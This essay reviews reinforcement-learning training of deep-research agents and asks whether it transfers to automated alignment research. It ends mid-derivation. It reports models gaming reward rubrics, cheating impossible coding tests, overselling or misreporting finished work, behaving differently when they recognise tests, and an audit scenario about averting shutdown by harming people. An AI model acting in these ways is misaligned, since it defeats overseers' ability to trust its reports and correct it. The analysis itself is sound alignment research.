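# Transfer of Deep-Research Training to Automated Alignment Research

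## Research agents, alignment research and the question of transfer

A deep-research agent is a language model that searches and reads over many steps, then writes an answer or report with citations. Google released a product called Deep Research in December 2024, OpenAI released one with the same name in February 2025, and other developers followed. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's repeated attempts at a task and makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Alignment research aims to make AI systems safe and faithful to the goals people intend for them. Some AI companies hope to hand much of this research to AI agents. Part of it resembles what deep-research agents already do, which is to read a literature, judge what it supports and write up a conclusion. The question of transfer is whether the training that made good deep-research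 agents would also help make good alignment researchers.

Transfer could happen in two ways. An agent trained to answer questions by searching might be better at alignment research without any further training. Or developers might reuse the training methods, rewarding agents for alignment work as they now reward them for cited reports. In both cases, the result depends heavily on what the training score actually measured.

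### From a question to a cited report

Suppose someone asks an agent whether language models behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested. The model writes a few lines of reasoning and then a search query, in a format that a surrounding program can parse. The program runs the query and adds the titles and snippets of the results to the model's context, the text the model reads before each step. The model picks a result and requests the page, which the program also adds to the context. The page may be a paper that uses the term "evaluation awareness". The agent now has a better search term, and uses it to look for replications, criticism and results on newer models. The loop can repeat dozens of times on a hard question. It ends when the model writes a report instead of another query, citing the pages its claims came from.

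During its research, the agent itself chooses which words to search for, which page to open, which of two conflicting papers to believe, and when to stop. These choices matter a good deal, since an agent that never finds the term the field uses for a phenomenon may write a fluent report about the wrong literature.

### Policy, reward and judge

Reinforcement learning shapes those choices. The policy is the rule by which an agent picks its next action, given everything it has seen so far. In a language model the policy consists of the network's weights, written θ, which give every possible next piece of text a probability. One complete run, from question to report, is a trajectory, written τ. The reward R(τ) is a number attached to that run, and training adjusts the weights to raise the average reward over the runs that the policy itself produces:

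$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)]$$

The reward R is the only information the training process has about which runs were good. If R only compares the final answer with an answer key, a run that reached the answer by careful reading gets the same score as one that reached it by guessing, and training makes both kinds of run more likely. R is also often given only once, at the end of the run, so a single score covers a long series of choices.

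Developers can check a short factual answer against an answer key, but for a ten-page report they commonly use a judge, a second language model that reads the report and returns a score. The judge sometimes works through a rubric, which is a weighted list of written criteria. A person who reads one report may never encounter the judge's mistakes, but the model being trained produces thousands of reports for the same judge and drifts towards whatever the judge overrates.

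### Three tasks in alignment research

In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike, who then co-led a team at OpenAI, described a plan to train a roughly human-level alignment researcher and ask it to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, argues that building such a researcher is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since people who could do the second could also do the first. Carlsmith adds that the automated researcher would work much faster than the few humans in the field.

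Alignment research is already partly automated. Leike, now at Anthropic, reported in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that by the start of 2026 the company's Claude models wrote almost all of the research code, ran standard workflows mostly on their own and did most of the transcript reading. They had also passed the alignment team's brainstorming interview. How much remains to be automated varies by task, and three tasks illustrate the range.

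The first is running an evaluation. Leike describes automated auditing, in which an auditing agent is given a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the model under test could avert by harming people. The auditor acts out the scenario and tries to elicit bad behaviour from the model, and a separate judge model gives the transcript a numerical score. Leike calls this "very imperfect" but also the best measure of alignment available.

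If the number improves from one model to the next, someone has to judge whether the new model is better behaved or better at spotting tests. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. The team removed a training dataset that had caused much of the model's awareness of being tested, and the finished model was both less aware and less misaligned. Leike's "best guess" from this and other checks was that awareness has some effect, but a minor one compared with the real progress. Going from test results to a claim about how the model behaves outside tests took a person's inference, which running the same audit again could not confirm.

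The last task is choosing the next direction. A team might spend its next three months on better audit scenarios, on tools that read a model's internal activity, or on something untried. It learns late whether the chosen project was worthwhile, and it usually never finds out how the rejected ones would have gone. Choosing therefore takes research judgment, the ability to tell before the results are in which questions, experiments and arguments deserve effort or belief. Leike points out that such decisions take a very small fraction of alignment research time, and suggests ways to work around a model's poor taste, such as letting it try many things and filtering the findings afterwards. That may well work for experiments that need few resources. But the time spent on these decisions is a weak measure of their importance, because a bad choice of direction wastes all the automated engineering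 that follows from it.

### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

Leike proposed a vocabulary for these differences in a 2024 essay, *Crisp and fuzzy tasks*. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sharpened it. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, which means people can verify the result and experts reliably agree on it. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone did it well. Crisp and fuzzy are the ends of a spectrum, with the audit near the crisp end and the other two sample tasks well towards the fuzzy one.

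Even the audit requires more judgement than it appears to. Bowkis and colleagues note that whoever runs one must decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the environment and how to read an ambiguous transcript. They imagine an agent that saves its test as "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can see the file name. The code would run without error and return a number, but that number would be worth very little because the model could tell it was being tested.

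A task can be fuzzy and still be fairly easy to train a model on. Hardly anyone could write down exact rules for whether a photograph contains a bus, yet people answer the question reliably, and their answers make good training data. The same is true of much ordinary writing. Training is harder on what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgment is also systematically flawed. Developers can reduce the effect of independent, random mistakes by averaging over more raters, but this doesn't remove a mistake that the raters share.

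Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. Physicists widely accepted the idea on little evidence until Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 led them to abandon it. A policy trained in 1880 on the approval of leading physicists would have learned to write aether theory that those physicists rated highly.

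Finished models already show a cruder form of the problem. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), an essay by Ryan Greenblatt drawing on experience using the models, describes systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test by Anthropic in which Claude Opus 4.7, given impossible coding tasks, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. A reviewer can catch most of this today, but Bowkis and colleagues worry about work in which the reviewer would not know what to look for.

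Researchers disagree about how much of alignment research belongs to this hard class, and so far they have relied more on argument than on training experiments. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a metric improved. In normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes. In conceptual research, they can do little except think about it. Carlsmith puts a large part of alignment research under normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, and expects automated empirical work to help them evaluate the conceptual part. Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic because they think even an ordinary alignment experiment ends in a judgment about how far its result applies to the system people care about.

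Leike takes a position between them. He calls automated alignment research a hard fuzzy task and concedes that Anthropic made little progress on such tasks in 2025, despite a good deal of effort. He also lists areas where researchers have made progress measurable. One is weak-to-strong generalisation, the study of how well a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor. Its metric is performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between a baseline and the best achievable score that a method closes. These examples count against the view that alignment research offers nothing to optimise. But a person had already chosen the metric in each area, so the examples do less to address the concern of Bowkis and colleagues, who doubt whether the metric tracks the right thing.

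### Feedback that is unsafe to collect

Many fields make progress despite having fuzzy tasks. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues on the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, Charlie Griffin (2026) gives a reason why progress may be harder in alignment. There is often a trade-off between getting direct feedback on a piece of work and getting it safely. A drug company could learn a lot by giving a new compound to everyone and counting the deaths, but this could be catastrophic. Testing the compound in a petri dish is safe but may reveal little about how it affects patients.

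Capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more capable, gets feedback that is fairly direct and fairly safe to collect. Griffin grants that it is hard to judge a research idea in isolation, but benchmark scores eventually show whether it worked, and a bad idea wastes some computing time and a few weeks. Business tasks are similar. A document on company culture is hard to grade, but a firm can look at its profits. Griffin claims only that collecting this feedback does no great harm; the rewards may be rare and noisy, and a system trained on them may still be misaligned.

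Testing alignment directly would mean deploying a misaligned superintelligence and correcting its weights after a catastrophe, so researchers have to rely on indirect signals. The most obvious signal is whether the research looks good to human evaluators, but Griffin thinks it may be unwise to optimise for that. Leike (2024) had made a similar point in a conference talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observing that when labels are missing, researchers either try the output and see what happens or pay a better expert to check it. Once models surpass the best experts, there is no better expert to pay. Researchers also don't want to let an agent act just to find out whether its actions would hurt someone.

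Bowkis and colleagues connect this to physicists' mistaken belief in the aether. Physics recovered because later experiments exposed the error, without much harm to anyone. An over-optimistic safety assessment can lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anything exposes the error, so trying again may not be possible.

The best reply is in Leike's 2026 essay, which argues that instead of aligning a superintelligence directly, people only have to build an automated researcher about as good as themselves and trustworthy enough to carry on the work. They can understand its research because alignment is their own field. This seems right for much present-day work, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. The reply is weaker when research uses systems that people can check to draw conclusions about systems that they cannot, because readers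 then have neither experience nor outcomes to judge it by. For Griffin, the crux is whether anyone can find alignment tasks whose feedback is both tolerably safe and tolerably direct. A substitute task might work, though Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on one is only as good as the evaluation behind it.

There may be little time to find out whether deep-research training transfers to alignment research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the gain to AI's help with the research. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR also cautioned that the speed-up might not extend to "messy" tasks that are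 harder to define, which make up much of alignment research.

### Six sources of reward

Training a research agent requires a source of scores. Six sources are available or under discussion, and a high score means something different with each.

| Reward source | What produces the score | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | Comparison of the final answer with an answer key | Whether the agent found a fact that someone already knew |
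| Cited support | Comparison of each claim with the document cited for it | Whether the source backs the claim |
| Rubrics and judges | A language model, with or without a list of criteria | Whether the output meets the criteria as the judge reads them |
| Community approval | Citation counts, review scores or online attention | How a field received the work |
| Measured experiments | A run of the agent's code and a reading of the chosen metric | Whether the method moved that metric |
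| Later-resolved predictions | The event or result, once it is in | Whether the agent's forecast was accurate |

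## How deep-research agents are trained and what the training improved

Early open-source research agents were trained on questions with known answers. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained small models from Alibaba's Qwen family to answer factual questions using a search engine. This is retrieval-verified training, in which each question has a short known answer that a search can turn up, and the reward depends only on whether the model gives that answer. Later developers kept the search loop and changed the reward.

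### Rewarding a short answer

Search-R1 prompts the model to reason first and then write either a search query or a final answer, each between its own pair of markers. When the model writes a query, the surrounding program fetches three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and adds them to the context. If the model writes neither, the program inserts an instruction to rethink. The run ends when the model answers or reaches its action limit. The program then gives a reward of 1 if the answer exactly matches the answer key and 0 otherwise.

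A run mixes text the model wrote with text the search engine returned. An update over the whole run would also adjust the model's probability of producing the Wikipedia passages, so Jin and colleagues excluded those passages from the update. Average accuracy across seven question sets was 43.1% with the exclusion and 34.3% without it.

Jin and colleagues trained on two of the seven question sets and kept the other five for testing. An untrained model of the same size, given passages from an ordinary search, averaged 30.4%. Reinforcement learning on the same questions without a search tool reached 27.6%, so most of the improvement came from using search. The model searched more often as training went on, although the reward did not depend on the number of searches. It scored 19.6% on MuSiQue, compared with 5.8% for the untrained model with search. MuSiQue was not used in training, and its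 questions require several linked facts. *ReSearch* (2025), a parallel project, also trained a model to search by rewarding final outcomes, without worked examples of reasoning to imitate.

### Comparing attempts at the same question

A reward of 1 means little until one knows how hard the question was. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics and several research agents later adopted, deals with this by sampling a group of outputs for the same question. Each output gets an advantage, the number that determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages it. The advantage is the output's reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

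$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets four answers right. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer −1. If only one answer is right, the mean falls to 0.125 and the standard deviation to about 0.33, so the right answer has an advantage of about 2.6. Rare successes therefore count for more, as do rare failures. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges advantages on any question where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that drops this division.

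If all eight reports get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A research mistake that all eight share doesn't lower any report's score relative to the others, even if the judge notices it. If all eight are poor but their rewards differ, training still reinforces the best of them.

The advantage also applies to every piece of text in the output, so when a run ends well, training reinforces its pointless searches along with the useful ones. *Dr.Credit* (September 2026) addresses this problem by using rubrics to assign credit within a research run.

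Jin and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) by default, which is older than GRPO and trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. In their comparison, GRPO learned faster, but its reward collapsed after many steps, while PPO stayed stable.

*DeepSeekMath* also reports that after GRPO training, a majority vote over many attempts was right more often, but the chance that at least one attempt was right did not improve. The training seemed to make the model more reliable at producing answers it could already reach. A higher score after such training therefore may not reflect a new ability, although this result comes from a 7-billion-parameter model solving mathematics problems and may not hold for agents that find new information by searching.

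### A score for long reports

Exact matching has no obvious equivalent for a long report. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) set out to train an agent directly on long reports. They released the work in November 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They give two reasons why short-answer training does not extend to reports. First, a research question usually leaves open what a good answer should contain, so a small set of fixed criteria will miss much of what matters. Second, a judge often needs to look up recent information to assess the answer.

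Their solution is a rubric reward, with a separate rubric for each question. A judge gives the report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. With weights $w_k$ and judge scores $J_k$, the reward is

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k J_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

Suppose the question is whether language models behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested. One criterion, with weight 2, is that the report gives results on recent models. Another, with weight 1, is that it explains how researchers measure awareness of testing. A third, with weight −1, describes the flaw of treating a model's remark that it is being tested as proof that the model would otherwise have behaved badly. If a report fully meets the first criterion, half meets the second and has the flaw, the judge gives it scores of 1, 0.5 and 1. Its reward is (2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 − 1 × 1) / (2 + 1) = 0.5. Without the flaw, its reward would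 be 0.83.

Before training starts, a program searches the web or a database of papers for each question, and a language model writes the first rubric criteria from the results. These criteria are used throughout training. At each training step, the agent writes eight reports on the same question. The rubric-writing model then reads all eight, including their search results, and adds positive and negative criteria. Positive criteria describe a strength or a relevant finding that the rubric does not yet cover, and negative criteria describe bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look accurate.

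The program removes any added criterion on which all eight reports score the same and keeps at most five of the rest, those with the widest spread of scores. This suits GRPO, which can only learn from differences in score between reports. However, a criterion can separate the current reports without being important. The instructions to the rubric writer also exclude criteria that apply equally to all the reports. An error that all eight reports share therefore tends to affect neither the added criteria nor the advantages.

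Searching made the criteria more specific. Of the criteria that a model wrote from memory, 22% stated a particular fact that the answer should contain, compared with 56% of the initial search-based criteria and 52% of those added in training. In a small trial on one question, which asked for a survey paper, some of the model's answers contained irrelevant Python code. Shao and colleagues had not anticipated this, but the rubric writer added a criterion against it, and such code became less common.

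Rewriting the criteria helped modestly. With only the initial search-based criteria, average performance was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training continued. Both versions beat training on random rewards, an important control because Qwen models sometimes improve even when the reward is meaningless.

### The added citation reward

DR Tulu also has a source-support reward for claims that the cited documents back up. A program splits the report into claims. For each cited claim, the judge rates the source's support as full (1), partial (0.5) or absent (0), and its relevance as 1 or 0. If a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needed one. The F1 score, an average that stays low when either rating is low, combines the two ratings. A relevant source that partly supports a claim scores 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or about 0.67.

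The citation reward is 0.6 times the average F1 plus 0.4 times the share of cited identifiers that match documents the agent retrieved. An unsound argument can still earn the full reward because the judge evaluates each claim separately.

Shao and colleagues switched this reward off after 650 training steps because it was slow to compute and had stopped adding much. To test its effect, they trained from there to step 1,300 with and without it. The run without it averaged 61.2 on four benchmarks and the run with it averaged 60.6, which suggests the rubric produced most of the later gains. But citation performance eventually fell in the main run, and they turned the reward back on for steps 3,350 to 4,000. The comparison was probably too short to show the decline.

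### Results on long reports

Shao and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate about 16,000 research runs, most of them produced by GPT-5. They then used reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions that call for long answers, which took roughly 27,000 GPU hours. They tested the resulting agent on four benchmarks: ScholarQA (scientific literature), HealthBench (medicine), ResearchQA (many academic fields), and DeepResearchBench (general topics).

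| Agent | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, 7 billion parameters | 22.2 | −0.1 | 27.9 | 9.5 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, 30 billion parameters | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-8B with search, no further training | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 |
| DR Tulu after imitation | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 |

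DR Tulu averages 65.6, about the same as OpenAI's Deep Research at 64.9. Search-R1 averages 14.9. Tongyi DeepResearch, a larger agent from Alibaba whose training also centred on short answers, averages 50.0.

These comparisons exaggerate what short-answer training failed to teach, because Search-R1 started from an older model and Tongyi's agent does not produce citations. The ScholarQA score is the mean of four parts: coverage of the rubric, relevance, citation precision (whether cited sources support their claims) and citation recall (whether claims have the support they need). Tongyi's agent scored 89.5 for coverage and 96.4 for relevance, close to DR Tulu's 92.4 and 98.8, but zero for both citation measures. The missing citations therefore account for about 40 of the 42 points between the two agents on ScholarQA, and about 10 points of DR Tulu's 15.6-point average lead across the four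 benchmarks.

An experiment within the DR Tulu project gives cleaner evidence. When Shao and colleagues removed the long reports from the imitation stage, performance fell substantially on every long-form benchmark. When they removed the short-answer examples, long-form performance barely changed. Transfer from long reports to short answers was stronger. Reinforcement learning on long reports alone raised average accuracy on three short-answer tests from 58.0% to 61.3%, though the model already had some of the necessary skill from imitating short-answer runs.

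When Shao and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, the model reached a higher training reward but did much worse on the benchmarks. They suggest that the model may have learned to satisfy preferences peculiar to the training judge, or that the judge relied on superficial features when all the reports were weak. Among runs from the same starting model, reward and benchmark scores usually rose together.

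### Building the rubric before the question

DR Tulu starts with a question and then works out what a good answer should contain. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, June 2026) reverses this order, starting with a topic sampled from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers. A language model divides the topic into narrower questions, retrieves documents for each and divides again, to a maximum depth of three. It keeps only the questions that the documents can answer, which produces an evidence tree with about 55 nodes. The model then works up from the narrowest questions to write one broad research question and the criteria for judging an answer.

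A second model checks that the evidence supports the criteria and that the question asks for what the criteria reward. It kept 9,064 of 9,838 examples but revised nearly all of them. The average rubric has seven criteria. About 58% of criteria are factual, and the rest concern comparison, synthesis or reasoning.

The composite reward has four parts:

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{cite}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{search}}$$

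The format part checks that the output has the expected structure, and the search part rewards using the retrieval tools enough. A report that scores 0.5 on the rubric, 0.8 on citations and 1 on both format and search gets 0.71. Under GRPO, format and search have less influence than their fixed weights suggest. Once every report in a group has full marks for both, subtracting the group mean cancels the 0.3 points they contribute, and only the rubric and citation scores still distinguish the reports.

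DeepRubric's main advantage is training efficiency. After 750 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, its 8-billion-parameter agent averaged 68.3 on three of DR Tulu's benchmarks, excluding HealthBench. Zhu and colleagues compare this with a DR Tulu checkpoint that averaged 68.2 after 9,700 GPU-hours. But that checkpoint came less than halfway through DR Tulu's training, and the final model averaged 69.8 on the same benchmarks. DeepRubric reached 69.4 when trained on twice as many questions.

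Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the rubrics could detect false statements. They changed three to five facts, such as names or dates, in each of 750 reports. The original scored higher than the altered copy in 93.9% of pairs with rubrics from the evidence tree, compared with 86.8% with rubrics written from the question after a search. This is direct evidence that the evidence-tree rubrics provide a better reward. However, 46 altered reports still scored at least as well as the originals with these rubrics, and training on this reward would not discourage those errors.

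It is less clear how much searching helps when a model writes rubrics from a finished question. Shao and colleagues found search-based rubrics about 1 point better than rubrics written from memory, while Zhu and colleagues found them 1.5 points worse. The two studies used different training questions and benchmarks, so their results do not directly contradict each other. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (September 2026) reuses DR Tulu's training data but leaves the rubrics fixed, so researchers have not settled on rewriting them.

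### Which qualities improved

The clearest gains were in citation. Between the imitation stage and the end of reinforcement learning, DR Tulu's citation precision on ScholarQA rose from 65.3 to 90.5, its citation recall from 51.6 to 71.6, and its rubric coverage from 81.4 to 92.4. On DeepResearchBench, ratings for comprehensiveness and depth rose by 8 to 9 points, but readability rose by only 3.

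There is less evidence of better factual accuracy. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, an early reinforcement-learning checkpoint scored 75.9%, compared with 75.5% after imitation training. Accuracy rose more on WebWalkerQA, which requires navigating websites, from 31.9% to 39.0%. Shao and colleagues also worked with medical experts on 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants. DR Tulu found more of the expert-annotated facts than the untrained Qwen3 model with search, but fewer than systems built on GPT-5 and Gemini. Its accuracy probably depends a good deal on the underlying model as well as on the training.

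Training that improves coverage can also reduce accuracy. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with rubric rewards but no search. Even when the training judge was accurate, strong judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while strong judges without a rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant. DR Tulu did not fully show this pattern, since its relevance score improved. But its four main benchmarks all use rubrics, so they could easily miss a loss that only a reader without a rubric would notice.

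A reward for accuracy alone discourages false claims, but a report that says very little can score as high as a thorough one. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) describes such a reward, which a report receives only if a judge finds no unsupported or contradictory sentences in it.

All these tests left out some qualities that matter for alignment research. The benchmarks supply the question and grade the report immediately, so they do not measure whether an agent can choose a question worth months of work or whether its conclusions hold up later. The gene-variant test scored synthesis, but a report could earn that score with a single statement about how its sources relate, even if its conclusion did not follow from them.

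## When training on a substitute task improves the real one

When developers cannot score the work they care about, they can train an agent on a task that is easier to score and hope the skill carries over. DR Tulu's imitation stage tested this on a small scale, and its short-answer examples did little to improve the agent's long reports. Shao and colleagues could find this out only because they could also score the long reports.

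### The true task and the training proxy

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the true task, which is the one people want done, from the training proxy, an easier task that stands in for it during training. In their example, the true task is designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is predicting the outcomes of existing honesty evaluations. A developer can score those predictions automatically because the results are already recorded.

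There is good reason to expect some transfer, because both tasks involve predicting how models behave, and an agent that learns to do this well may have worked out in some detail what drives that behaviour. But the recorded outcomes only cover behaviour inside the evaluations. If models usually recognise these tests and tell the truth while taking them, but lie more often elsewhere, the agent would learn to predict honest answers and would nearly always be right. It might then design more experiments that models recognise as tests, and the results would look just as reassuring.

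If the aim is alignment research, everything a deep-research agent currently trains on is a proxy in this sense. Finding the paper that contains a known fact is fairly similar to the start of a literature review, but much less clearly similar to deciding what the literature implies for a model nobody has built yet.

### What transfer requires

Training on a proxy works only if three conditions hold. First, performance on the proxy must reliably indicate performance on the true task. Second, this relationship must persist when the agent moves from training to deployment, where it will meet different models and questions. Third, the agent must still perform well after that move.

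The agent that predicts honesty evaluations could fail on any of these. If the evaluations never measured honesty, the coupling is missing from the start. If they measured it well in one generation of models but the next generation recognises them, the agent may keep predicting outcomes accurately while the experiments it designs stop revealing anything about honesty. Or the evaluations may remain sound while the agent's predictions get worse, because the new models behave in ways its training never covered.

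Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the move to deployment than about whether the two tasks are coupled. Developers can narrow the gap between training and deployment with online learning, which keeps training the agent on data from its deployment. This seems right for an agent whose predictions get worse, since fresh evaluation results would correct it. It is less convincing if the two tasks are no longer coupled, because the fresh data would come from the same evaluations that had stopped measuring honesty.

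Checking the coupling is harder still. The obvious test is to train several agents to different levels on the proxy and see whether the better ones also do better on the true task. That requires a score for the true task, and developers usually turn to a proxy because they don't have one. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if developers do have a score but it is too slow or expensive to train on, it could be more efficient to train on the proxy and use that score only to confirm that the skill transferred.

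Researchers have proposed two ways to validate a proxy when no trustworthy score exists. One is to understand generalisation well enough to predict which proxies will transfer. The other is scalable oversight, which covers methods that help people evaluate work they could not evaluate unaided, often by breaking one hard judgment into several easier ones. Some of these smaller judgments would still be fuzzy, and existing methods have no good way to combine evidence whose errors are correlated. Both approaches remain open research problems.

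Researchers could practise on tasks with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that a domain expert can grade but a non-expert cannot, and research problems solved after the model's training cutoff. A team could train a model on several substitute tasks and see which ones improved its work on the solved problems. Older and weaker models would be useful for this because more research has appeared since their cutoff.

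This would replace much argument with measurement, and it is probably the most useful proposal in the paper. But it is biased toward problems that experiments could settle, because those are overrepresented among the problems the field has already solved. A proxy that transfers to solved problems might still fail on questions about systems that nobody can safely test.

### Training on ever more verifiable tasks

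Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more optimistic about generalisation. In a February 2026 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Dario Amodei*), he explained why using the history of pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of literary writing and did not generalise well to other kinds of text. GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. Given a list of house sizes and prices, a model could continue the pattern with a rough linear regression, although it had never seen that exact problem.

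Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is following the same path. Developers started with mathematics contests, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks. On this view, a new training task is useful more for the breadth it adds than for the particular skill it teaches. When Patel suggested that emphasising verification showed a lack of belief in generalisation, Amodei replied that "substantial generalization" from verifiable tasks to others was already visible.

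He did express some doubt about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR or writing a novel. In the disappointing scenario he described, models master every verifiable task and many of those skills generalise, but not far enough to cover the tasks that are hard to verify.

Bowkis and colleagues cite this interview and explain the evidence differently. Models already do well at some fuzzy tasks, including writing, but people can judge writing reliably enough to train models on their judgments. Training on similar tasks, with feedback from people or from models criticising their own output, would explain the skill without any transfer from mathematics or code. If so, the skill is little evidence of how models would do on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, where the same feedback would be unreliable.

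Neither side has an experiment that separates the two explanations. Commercial models go through both kinds of training, so a finished model that writes well is consistent with either. A cleaner test would take two copies of a model, give one extra training on verifiable tasks only, and compare them on fuzzy work that neither had practised. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* that skills from verified training often work outside the training tasks, but less well. That position seems sensible on the current evidence.

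### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

Since that interview, the most impressive support for Amodei's view has come from mathematics. Kai Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) recounts six months of results. In May an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem about points in the plane. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several programs that check formal proofs written in Lean.

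Few people expected this so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

These results suggest that reinforcement learning can produce some judgment about intermediate steps when the final result is checkable. None of these problems had an answer key. A proof checker can determine whether a finished argument is valid, but not which analogy to pursue or when to abandon an approach, and a long proof depends on many such choices. *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), an interview with an OpenAI researcher, describes the Navier–Stokes effort as 10,000 agents working for 88 hours. Agents with no sense of which approaches were promising would probably have wasted most of that time.

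However, the real task in each of these cases was also checkable. The agents had to make the large step from solved problems to unsolved ones, but not from work that a program can score to work that nothing can score. The results also come from finished models, so we can't tell from them which part of the training was responsible.

Progress has been slower in the parts of mathematics that a proof checker does not score. Toby Ord, in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, argues that choosing questions and inventing new fields are a level above proof, much as proof is a level above calculation, and that AI has yet to learn them. A person also helped steer the most famous result. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began the search in an easier setting, then steered it to another where he might combine two ideas.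 He says Claude made a key suggestion near the end.

Exposition lagged too. The proof is 17 million lines of code, and Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Alberto Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. This is weak evidence about transfer. Models may write badly where no checker rewards clarity, but the argument may also have no short explanation yet.

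In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) accepts that progress favoured the checkable parts of mathematics, but suggests that a field can perhaps advance a long way without AI that can ask profound questions, since AI solved a problem of this difficulty without that ability. Patel expects this to matter even more in AI research than in mathematics, because AI companies care mainly about whether a new method trains better models and much less about theory.

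Cindy Wu objected that this skips the hard part, defining a metric that models cannot game. Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that capabilities research already has good metrics. One is how accurately a model predicts text held out of its training data, which directly measures progress in pretraining.

That is a strong answer for capabilities research, but it doesn't apply to alignment, because there is no held-out dataset of misaligned actions by superintelligent systems. AI's record in mathematics makes it quite likely that agents will become excellent at the well-defined parts of alignment research, such as proving theorems and improving a chosen metric. It gives much less reason to expect that they will recognize when the metric has stopped measuring alignment. Even Patel describes GPT-6 as a narrow intelligence that can solve the hardest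 problems in mathematics but cannot replace a video editor.

### A condition for improvement

If researchers can score the real task at least occasionally, they don't have to rely on argument alone to judge whether training transfers to it. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Christine Ye and Benton, 2026) derives an approximate condition for when training on one score raises another. In the paper's setup, an expert's scores are the real target, and a cheaper judge's scores drive the training.

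Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives output $y$ to prompt $x$. The average expert score, $J_{\text{exp}}$, adds up the expert's score $R_{\text{exp}}$ for each possible output, weighted by that output's probability, and averages over prompts. One small step of training changes each probability roughly in proportion to its current size and to the output's advantage $A_{\text{pr}}$ under the judge:

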